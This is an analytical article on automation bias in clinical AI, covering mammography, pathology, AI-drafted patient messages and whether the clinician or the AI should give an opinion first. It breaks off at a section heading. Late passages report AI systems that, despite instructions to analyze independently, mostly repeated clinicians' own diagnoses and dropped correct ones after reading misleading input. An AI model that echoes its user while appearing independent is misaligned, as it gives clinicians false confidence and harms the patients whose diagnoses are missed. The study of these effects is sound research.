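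Anyone who gives weight to an AI's output will do worse on cancers chosen because the AI missed them, so Taib and colleagues would have found some loss even in sensible readers. The size of the loss is still troubling. These readers had little experience with AI, so they had not had years of reliable results from which to learn to trust it. Even so, when they used it, they missed almost half of the cancers they had found on their own.

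Taib and colleagues advise developers to set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They also ask developers not to increase the number of marks, because reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. For any given AI, these requests conflict, because lowering the score at which a mark appears will catch more cancers but also put more marks on healthy breasts.

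Another option is to tell the reader how much to trust the AI on each image. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist in Cologne whose own experiment appears below, suggests displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, describes a mammography system of this sort that researchers have since presented. It detected 93% of cancers, and 94.6% of the women it cleared had no cancer, which means that about one cleared woman in 19 did. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in ordinary screening, so the test must have included a far higher share of cancers than a clinic would see. Neither figure measures whether readers searched harder when the system warned them that it was unsure.

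### A study in which radiologists found more cancers

A week after the eye-tracking study appeared in *Radiology*, McCabe and colleagues published an apparently opposite result in the same journal. They examined more than 577,000 screening mammograms read by 95 radiologists at 109 US sites. With AI, general radiologists went from finding 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about as many as breast imaging specialists found with the same system. The specialists did not improve significantly. Axente (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, summarizes the results for DeepHealth, which makes the system and employs McCabe.

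The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.40% instead of 9.06%. That is about 13 extra recalls per 1,000 women for 1.2 extra cancers, or about 11 for each additional cancer found.

The study compared two periods and was not randomized. Radiologists used older detection software from September 2021 to May 2022 and the AI from August to December 2022, according to *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, an earlier summary of the data. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists between the two periods, but anything else that changed that summer could have affected the results.

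Besides marking images, the AI system sent a case to a breast imaging specialist for another look if it found the examination suspicious and the radiologist had not recalled the woman. DeepHealth calls this step the Safeguard Review. Some of the additional cancers may have been found by the specialist and not through a better first reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, notes that radiologists knew about this second look, which may have influenced how many women they recalled. McCabe and colleagues had no data on cancers that surfaced between screenings, so they could not count those that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

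In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues that both results are real and that the human reader accounts for the difference. A simpler explanation is that Taib and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while McCabe and colleagues measured the average over everything the AI did, right or wrong.

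The same software can help readers find more cancers overall and still make them worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers detect 71% of those 10 without it and 39% with it. Readers using the AI then miss about three more of those 10 cancers. If its marks help them find more than three additional cancers among the other 90, it does more good than harm overall, but the women whose cancers it misses are still worse off than if their radiologists had not used it.

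### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Reviewers in these experiments could examine each image for at least as long as an ordinary reading takes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also tested reviewers under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

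The task matters because a genetic test of a tumor is reliable only if the sample contains enough tumor cells. One common method requires at least 25%. If a pathologist estimates 30% when the true figure is 15%, the test may miss a mutation, and the negative result will look trustworthy.

Experts made 560 estimates with AI and switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in 67 of them. In 29 of these cases they corrected their own mistake, and in 38 they abandoned a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%, which is in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other specialties.

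The 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The rate would be higher if it covered only the cases in which an expert started out right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 estimates might have changed without AI, because people who estimate the same image twice seldom give exactly the same number. The experts usually kept to their first judgments, though. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted those judgments, whether or not the suggestions were correct.

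Experts switched from right to wrong equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 estimates each. Their wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

There is better evidence that hurried experts leaned more on the AI. The researchers modeled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI without time pressure, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. If a sample contains 20% tumor cells, and the expert first estimates 20% and the AI 40%, the expert's final estimate would be about 28% without time pressure and 29% with it, leaving out the model's constant term. Both estimates are above the 25% line, even though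 the expert moved less than halfway toward the AI's estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues call this pull anchoring, but it is not obviously a mistake. They cite research suggesting that a sensible person should move about halfway toward independent, well-meant advice. On average, the AI made experts more accurate. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 points without time pressure and 15.3 with it. With AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so rushed experts with AI did better than unrushed experts working alone. The AI was very accurate on only about half the images, and experts also moved toward its worse estimates, though less far.

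A ten-second countdown on each image also differs from a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from specimens still waiting at the end of the day. Reviewers working under the countdown have no chance to get bored or tired of checking.

### Drafts for patients

Primary care physicians increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. The physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. This resembles the signing of the bus driver's admission note, and although it isn't diagnosis, a reply can contain a diagnostic error.

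Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 practicing physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted patient portal messages. Four contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening shortage of insulin, to a stomach bug.

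PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* tested whether 20 physicians would catch four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

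The draft about the child is the case most like premature closure. It offered a plausible explanation for the vomiting, and a physician had to think of a different disease to see the error, which only five of the 20 did. Physicians writing their own replies might also have missed some of these dangers, and the miss rates don't show how many. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts contributed to the misses, because a run of drafts that need no correction can make a reader less watchful.

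### Do explanations help?

Experience offers only limited protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help determine a patient's next steps. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

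| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are the most dramatic figures in the literature, but the comparison behind them is less well controlled than the one by Taib and colleagues. It compares images given correct suggestions with different images given wrong ones, rather than the same images with and without AI, so some of the difference could come from the images themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the experiment measured reactions to a supposed AI and that its results cannot be applied directly to a real product.

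A common proposal is to make the AI explain its reasoning so that reviewers can see when it is bad. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA similarly asks for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in a randomized experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states.

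Each clinician read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation based on the X-ray.

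Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations reduced the harm by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment led by Pesapane, explanations did help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI recommendations, and then with the recommendations and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 126 of 360 readings (35%) without the heatmap and in 63 (17.5%) with it.

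The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues deserves more weight because it was larger and decided at random who would see explanations. In the Milan experiment, the heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images twice and worked with the same flawed AI once, so they may have grown better at spotting its mistakes without the heatmaps. The two experiments also used different tasks, and a heatmap may be more useful to a breast specialist looking for one lesion than to a hospital physician weighing an X-ray against a patient's history. Pesapane himself warns in his essay that a heatmap shows which part of an image the AI relied on, but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

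### How often can the AI be wrong before it stops helping?

The figures from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough answer, because their experiment measured the same clinicians without AI, with a sound model and with a biased one. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI's output is biased. Without explanations, AI raises accuracy by 2.9 points in the remaining cases and lowers it by 11.3 points in the biased ones. The gains and losses cancel when

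(1 − *p*) × 2.9 = *p* × 11.3

which gives *p* = 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. If more than one case in five gets a biased output, clinicians would do better without the AI.

The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Inputs | Gain in points | Loss in points | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.9 | 11.3 | 20% |
| With explanations | 4.4 | 9.1 | 33% |
| No explanations, each lost diagnosis counted as twice as bad | 2.9 | 22.6 | 11% |
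| No explanations, least favorable ends of both confidence intervals | 0.5 | 15.5 | 3% |
| No explanations, most favorable ends of both confidence intervals | 5.2 | 7.2 | 42% |

The calculation treats the share of biased outputs as different from the share of wrong ones, because the standard model also made mistakes and the gain of 2.9 points already includes their effect. It assumes every correct diagnosis has the same value, although missing heart failure and missing pneumonia may have different consequences. It also leaves out the cost of the software and any time the software saves or takes.

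It also assumes that clinicians would react to a biased output the same way however common such outputs were, which is probably false. A physician who sees the software make an obvious mistake every morning will start to doubt it, which reduces both the loss and the gain. One who has not seen a mistake for a year may follow the next one without checking.

An overall gain in accuracy can also hide a loss for some patients. Suppose a model is systematically wrong for one patient in ten, perhaps because their illness looks unlike the cases it learned from. Accuracy for those patients falls by more than 11 points, but average accuracy still rises by about 1.5 points, so a hospital that measures only the average will keep the software.

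The break-even share also depends on how good the AI is. The models in this experiment barely improved on unaided clinicians, so a few bad outputs were enough to cancel the benefit. If a newer system raised accuracy by 10 points when sound and did as much harm as these models when biased, its break-even share would be 47%.

### Planted errors and ordinary ones

All these experiments contained far more errors than a clinic would tolerate. The AI was wrong in half the cases shown to the misled group in the ChatGPT trial, in 28 of the 60 cases in Taib and colleagues' study, and in four of the 18 patient messages. Researchers need this many because if only one draft in 100 were faulty, reviewers would have to read 10,000 drafts to see 100 errors.

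The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often drafts are faulty as well as how often reviewers miss the faults. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 22% of drafts were faulty and physicians missed two-thirds of those, so about 15% of all drafts were both faulty and uncorrected. If only 1% of drafts were faulty and the miss rate stayed the same, about seven drafts in 1,000 would go out with errors, which would still be several every week at a large clinic.

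The miss rate in these experiments may differ from the rate in ordinary work. Reviewers who meet an error in every third case may become suspicious and check more carefully than usual, which would make review look better than it is. They may also check less carefully because no patient will suffer from a mistake. Trials in real clinics, like the one by Tao and colleagues, cannot settle this by counting how many planted errors doctors catch, because researchers cannot knowingly give doctors wrong advice about real patients.

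The high proportion of cancers in the test creates a similar problem. In Taib and colleagues' test, the AI's result was negative in 20 cases, and 14 of those were cancers. In the invented screening clinic described earlier, only one in 900 AI-negative cases was a cancer. A reader who took a missing AI mark as a sign of health would almost always be right in that clinic, but would usually be wrong in this test. The result is a fair measure of what happens to women whose cancers the AI misses, but a poor guide to how many of them there are in ordinary screening.

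Planted errors also fall on different cases from real ones. A researcher can attach wrong advice to an easy case that a clinician would have got right alone. A real AI makes more of its mistakes on difficult cases, where the clinician is less sure and less able to challenge the advice. The eye-tracking study used an AI's real mistakes, and even without AI, its readers missed 29% of the cancers in those cases and wrongly recalled most of the healthy women.

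Reviewers of the written cases have one large advantage over a physician on a ward, because the evidence they need is in front of them. The cancer is on the mammogram, and the child's symptoms are in the message. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had a complete set of findings and chose among three diseases. The bus driver's senior physician had to think of a fourth, pulmonary embolism, and then order the scan that would reveal it.

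## Does it matter who gives an opinion first?

Several experiments have tested whether clinicians do better when they get advice before or after forming their own diagnosis, and the results seem at first to disagree.

### A list before the first question

In the British trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, 297 general practitioners each diagnosed nine simulated patients who had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short introduction with the patient's age, sex, risk factors, medical history and complaint, then asked any questions they liked. A researcher on the phone selected the matching answer, which appeared on the doctor's screen. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection.

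One group worked without help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The third group gave a diagnosis and a plan first, then saw a list of the conditions that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their answer.

Doctors were right in 63% of cases without help, 69% with the early list, and 65% with the late list. The early list led to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients and raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% (95% confidence interval 3% to 66%). The gain from the late list could be due to chance.

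The early list named 17 conditions on average and always included the correct diagnosis, which no real product does. The trial therefore measured how much a reliable list helps, but it could not show what happens when the list omits the patient's disease.

It also supports early advice over late advice less strongly than the percentages suggest, because the researchers compared each list only with no list. A rough calculation from their published figures gives odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.2 times as high with the early list as with the late one. The range is 0.95 to 1.5, so chance could explain that difference too.

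Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the trial with 150 Greek physicians and found a larger benefit from the early list, with odds of a correct diagnosis 1.67 times those of the unaided group. The odds ratio for the two countries combined was 1.40. In both countries, physicians who received the late list rarely changed their diagnosis, even though the list named alternatives and they could ask more questions.

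If an early list works by changing what doctors look for, it should change the questions they ask. The British doctors with the list did not ask significantly more questions or take longer. They may still have asked better questions, since a doctor can ask about recent surgery instead of coughing without asking more in total.

Some evidence for this comes from the group's 2017 simulation, in which 34 London general practitioners saw actors playing patients. Each doctor used their usual record system for six patients and, on a later day, a prototype for six others. The prototype showed a list of possible diagnoses as soon as the doctor entered the complaint. A later analysis of the doctors' notes found that they recorded mostly observations related to their final diagnosis when they worked without the list, but also recorded observations about other possibilities when they had it. However,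 the prototype required doctors to enter findings as they went along, and they coded about 12 items per patient instead of two, so the notes may show a change in record-keeping as well as in thinking.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58% with the prototype, without more tests or longer consultations. They always used it in the second session, so practice could have helped. The researchers found no significant improvement from one patient to the next within a session, but they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each successive patient in the first session and 13% in the second. Over six patients, even the smaller figure would add up to more than the 41% increase in odds they attributed to the software. The simulation also had no group that got the list late, so we can't tell from it whether early advice is better than late advice.

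### A list that confirms the doctor's own idea

In 2022, the same group published three online experiments with British family physicians on how an early list changes reasoning. They expected the list to make physicians less sure of their first diagnosis, more willing to seek information and fairer in judging it.

In the first experiment, 194 physicians read a short description, typed a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Each did this for two patients and saw a list of alternatives for one of them. After they received further, ambiguous findings, their certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

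In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven further facts, which the researchers had written to favor no diagnosis. Physicians who had seen the list rated these facts as more supportive of their own first diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps these physicians had found their own diagnosis on the list and felt reassured.

The third experiment tested that explanation by removing the most likely diagnosis from the list. Physicians who saw this shortened list had about twice the odds of changing their minds as those whose list included that diagnosis. But they did not change their minds significantly more often than physicians with no list. The researchers had also recruited the shortened-list group separately, so this was not a randomized comparison.

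The bus driver's physician, like many of those in the second experiment, found her own first diagnosis on the list.

These experiments contradict the earlier trials less directly than they seem to, because physicians in them had to name a diagnosis before seeing the list, while the physicians who benefited in Britain and Greece did not. The researchers suggest that stating a diagnosis and a level of certainty may have made physicians reluctant to change either. In all three experiments, physicians who were surer at the start changed their diagnosis less often.

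### Lists in Canada and in Swiss emergency departments

A Canadian experiment found that the timing of a computer's suggestions made little difference. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practicing physicians used Isabel, a commercial program that suggests diagnoses. Both early and late use increased the number of diagnoses they considered and their chance of being right. The experiment's trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, shows that the researchers had predicted a larger benefit from early use.

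The registry entry defines early use as after the patient's main complaint and late use as after all the information is available. Late use was different in the British trial, where a doctor who had settled on the wrong disease might never have asked the question that mattered. A late list should work better for someone who already has every finding and only needs to think of the disease that fits.

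A large trial has also tested Isabel with real patients. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, followed 1,204 adults who came to four Swiss emergency departments with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The departments alternated between periods with and without the program. When they used it, a resident physician took the history, examined the patient, entered the findings and read the program's suggestions before ordering further tests.

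The researchers counted a possible diagnostic problem if, within 14 days, the patient died, needed unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis, or if a patient on a ward unexpectedly moved to intensive care within a day. This happened to 18% of patients both with and without the program. The measure is crude, because when specialists reviewed a sample of records, they found a missed opportunity to diagnose in only 54% of the patients who met these criteria. The result is also compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 23% with the program, so the trial may have missed a modest benefit.

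Hautz and colleagues tested giving the list only after the resident had questioned and examined the patient. They also excluded patients whose existing illness had worsened and those whom another doctor had referred with a diagnosis. The trial therefore left out most patients who arrive with a diagnosis, for whom an early list might have had more errors to correct.

### A chatbot before or after the clinician

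Language models can give a ranked answer with reasons, which makes their advice easier to adopt than a bare list of diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, as well as their usual references. Access to the model seemed to help very little. The median score was 76% for physicians who had it and 74% for those who did not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

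The physicians with GPT-4 may have asked it poor questions, kept to their own first ideas or dismissed good suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The physicians could use the chatbot whenever they liked, so the trial also could not compare consulting it before forming an opinion with consulting it afterward.

Everett and colleagues set out to do so with the same cases and scoring scheme. They instructed GPT-4 to work in a more structured way, offering five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, then comparing its analysis with the clinician's, pointing out where the two agreed and criticizing each diagnosis. The researchers assigned 27 clinicians to an AI-first workflow and 43 to a clinician-first workflow. Those in the clinician-first group completed the case with ordinary resources, then revised their answers after seeing the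 AI's analysis.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Clinician-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points. The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's answers before they saw the AI's. Some of their improvement may therefore come from taking a second look, and the trial did not test the effect of a second look without AI.

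The score includes points for plausible alternative diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis, and the next steps. The last two matter most to a patient, and the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on them. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary results, and the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points.

A late opinion still helped a lot. After seeing the AI's analysis, clinicians in the clinician-first group improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Eight of the gains were from no points to full marks, while 11 of the 12 losses were of a single point. These clinicians were far more willing to revise than the British and Greek physicians who received a late list. The AI had given them reasons to change, and they already had the findings they needed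 to check them.

### An AI that has already read the answer

The clinician-first group may have done slightly worse because the AI had less to add. The clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and although the AI was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, it often failed to. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

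Everett and colleagues got the lower figures by comparing the AI's analysis with the answers of clinicians in the other group, which it had never seen. If those figures show how often the AI would have agreed without help, then about 15 of every 16 complete agreements on diagnosis happened because the AI had read the clinician's answer. A clinician who saw "both" beside each of her diagnoses would have had good reason to feel more confident, even though the AI had mostly repeated her answers.

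The sample was small, with 29 clinicians' cases from each group, drawn from only two of the six patients. There was complete agreement in 14 cases in one group and one case in the other. Everett and colleagues decided on this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The gap is still large enough to matter for the design of a clinician-first system. Researchers have since studied how clinicians steer models in simulations.

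The clinician's influence on the AI also complicates the comparison of the two orders. In the AI-first group, clinicians read an analysis that the AI had made from the case alone. In the clinician-first group, many read one that their own answer had influenced. The trial therefore changed both the timing of the advice and its content. A hospital could prevent this influence with the arrangement described earlier, in which the clinician and the AI each record an opinion before seeing the other's.

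The extra time clinicians need when they go first is also uncertain. Six clinicians in the clinician-first group did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding them raises the extra time per case from 57 to 92 seconds and makes it statistically significant.

### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their findings before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them. The researchers took the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

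Overall, the AI-first radiologists were right about 91% of the findings and the clinician-first ones about 90%. These figures are high partly because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. The results below cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

| Accuracy | AI-first | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
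| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

One would expect this pattern if early advice sways people whether or not it is correct. With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the differences would favor showing the AI's opinion first unless the AI was wrong about more than a third of the findings. The AI in this study was wrong about 6% of all findings, so the loss of accuracy on those findings did not show in the average.

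There is stronger evidence that the AI's marks made the AI-first radiologists more likely to report the marked findings. The software put a red triangle beside any finding it scored 60% or higher. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over it. Clinician-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. The evidence in the image can hardly differ much between a score of 59% and one of 60%, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump.

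Radiologists who gave their opinion first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for radiologists who saw the AI's opinion first. A hospital that had radiologists go first would preserve their independent opinions but might get little benefit from the software.

When radiologists in the AI-first group reported something the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the clinician-first group. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Seeing the AI disagree from the start may have made them less sure of themselves, which could protect a patient when a colleague is available.

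### Rare hormone diseases

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found the opposite effect of order on agreement. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model with a search of medical literature. They tested it on 82 difficult cases in endocrinology, the specialty that treats hormone disorders. PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 57% of the cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone and 66% for one senior specialist.

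In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then revised their answers after seeing PULSE's. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% in the serial group and 45–62% in the concurrent group. But the serial group's final answers matched PULSE's more closely. The correlation between physician and AI in getting the first-listed diagnosis right was 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group.

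The published percentages imply that PULSE's first diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. Each specialist in the serial group recorded a diagnosis first but still ended up right in at most three of those 35. Physicians in the concurrent group were right in three to 14.

That comparison is far from conclusive. The two groups contained different physicians, only 11 in total. Most of the cases PULSE got wrong were probably hard for everyone, so the serial group may have had few correct answers to abandon. The concurrent group also did worse in more of the cases PULSE got right. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians who had PULSE from the start treated it as one more source of information, whereas those who saw it afterwards treated it as a correction.

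### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments used the same words, early and late, for quite different situations.

| Experiment | What the software offered | What clinicians could still find out | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and Greek list trials | An unranked list of about 17 diseases | Whatever they asked about the patient | The right disease was always listed |
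| Everett and colleagues | Five ranked diagnoses, with evidence and next steps | Nothing more about the patient | The AI alone scored 87% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | A score and a yes or no for each of 33 findings | Nothing beyond one X-ray | Right about 94% of findings |
| Huang and colleagues | A leading diagnosis and alternatives | Nothing beyond the written case | First diagnosis right in 57% of cases |

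A broad list and a single answer can have opposite effects at the start of a case. A doctor given 17 diseases in random order has to ask questions that would tell them apart before she can use the list. If the software shows her only heart failure, she can agree and stop. So the success of early lists in Britain and Greece is not evidence for showing clinicians an AI's top diagnosis early. The bus driver's list combined the two, because it was broad enough to include embolism but ranked heart failure first.

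The two studies also gave different kinds of late advice. In the British trial, doctors received a list of diagnoses without arguments and mostly ignored it. Everett and colleagues' AI gave arguments for and against each diagnosis, and clinicians often changed their answers. Neither result shows what a clinician would do if a late AI opinion gave her good reason to suspect a disease but she had to go back to the patient to check.

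The veterinary and endocrinology results probably differ largely because of how much the clinicians knew compared with the AI. The veterinary radiologists were doing their daily work and were nearly as accurate as the software, so they had good reason to keep their answers when its answer differed from theirs. The junior endocrinologists faced diseases that many of them had never seen, and the AI was right far more often than they were, so adopting its answer was usually sensible. A clinician who is asked to record a diagnosis first will defend it only if she thinks she has reason to.

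The most serious gap is in cases where the AI is wrong. If an AI is usually right, AI-first looks good on average because moving clinicians toward the AI's answers usually makes them more accurate. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and their main scores combine the cases where the AI helped with any where it misled. Their trial therefore supports AI-first for an AI about as good as theirs, but it provides little evidence about how well patients are protected when the AI makes a mistake.

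### A trial that would separate order from correctness

Researchers could settle much of this by randomizing both whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first and whether the AI's advice is right or wrong. Each case would have a right and a wrong version of the advice, written or generated in advance, and every version would appear in both orders, so differences between easy and hard cases would cancel out. Fixing the advice beforehand would also stop the AI from copying the clinician's answer.

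Suppose the trial produced these invented results. The last two columns show what they would mean in a hospital where the AI is wrong in 10% or 30% of cases.

| Order | Clinician right when AI is right | Clinician right when AI is wrong | Overall, AI wrong in 10% | Overall, AI wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 88% | 50% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| Clinician-first | 85% | 62% | 82.7% | 78.1% |

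The better order depends on the AI's error rate, and the two orders do equally well when the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. Even when AI-first is better overall, it does 12 percentage points worse than clinician-first for patients the AI gets wrong. A hospital might still prefer clinician-first if those patients tended to have dangerous diseases.

That loss would be hard to detect in a trial with only naturally occurring errors. Everett and colleagues analyzed 108 AI-first and 146 clinician-first cases. If the AI had been wrong in 10% of them, the comparison would have had only about 11 and 15 cases. Detecting a drop from 62% to 50% with 80% power takes about 270 wrong-advice cases in each order, and somewhat more because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. If half the cases had planted errors, each order would need about 540 cases in total, or 90 clinicians with six cases each.

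To answer the question about premature closure, the trial would also need a group working without AI, which would show whether wrong advice does harm or merely fails to help. It would need another group that takes a second look without AI, to show how much clinicians gain from the extra time. Some participants should get a broad, unranked list instead of a single answer.

If clinicians also chose their own questions and tests, the researchers could record whether those who read the AI's diagnosis of heart failure first ever asked about an operation. They could also record whether those who first wrote down heart failure themselves went back to ask about an operation after the AI disagreed.

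## Does a second AI check escape the first framing?

In the bus driver's case, the senior physician could have pasted the admission note into a second program and asked whether it agreed. The program would have read "worsening heart failure" before producing a diagnosis, just as she had, though it wouldn't have been tired at the end of a night shift or had an earlier diagnosis of its own to defend. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, describe a common hope that language models will be a safety net, correcting clinicians who are wrong and building on the reasoning of those who are right.

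### What a clinician's list does to a model's list

Lopez and colleagues tested what happens in this situation, using 61 hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration produced a differential and a list of next steps 20 times per case under each of three conditions:

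- The model saw the case alone.
- It also saw an expert's differential, which included the right diagnosis, and the expert's next steps.
- It saw the same differential with the right diagnosis removed, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

Whenever a model saw a clinician's reasoning, its instructions were to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

Compared with seeing the case alone, models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when they saw the expert's reasoning, and 5.4 points less often when they saw the misleading reasoning. With misleading reasoning, 14 of the 21 configurations did significantly worse. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.2 points for one setting of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

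The misleading differential was fairly mild, because it contained no false facts and kept the expert's other candidates. Models that could find a diagnosis on their own dropped it after reading a clinician's list that left it out. The bus driver's physician, who suspected heart failure or a chest infection, would have given a model this kind of list.

Lopez and colleagues attribute these changes to content steering, in which the models incorporate the clinician's suggestions into their answers. Good clinicians and good models often agree anyway, so the researchers measured steering as the increase in overlap over what the model produced alone. The share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. This steering is harder for a clinician to notice than flattery, because she can't easily tell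 which items on the model's list came from hers.

The 20.4-point gain is less useful than it sounds, because a clinician who already has the right diagnosis on her list doesn't need the model to find it, although a model that ranks it first may help her choose. A second check matters most for patients whose diagnosis she has missed, and for them, sharing her list makes the model less likely to help. GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on the case alone and 65.1% after the misleading input, so it would miss about ten more diagnoses per 100 such patients if she shared her list.

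### Harmful next steps

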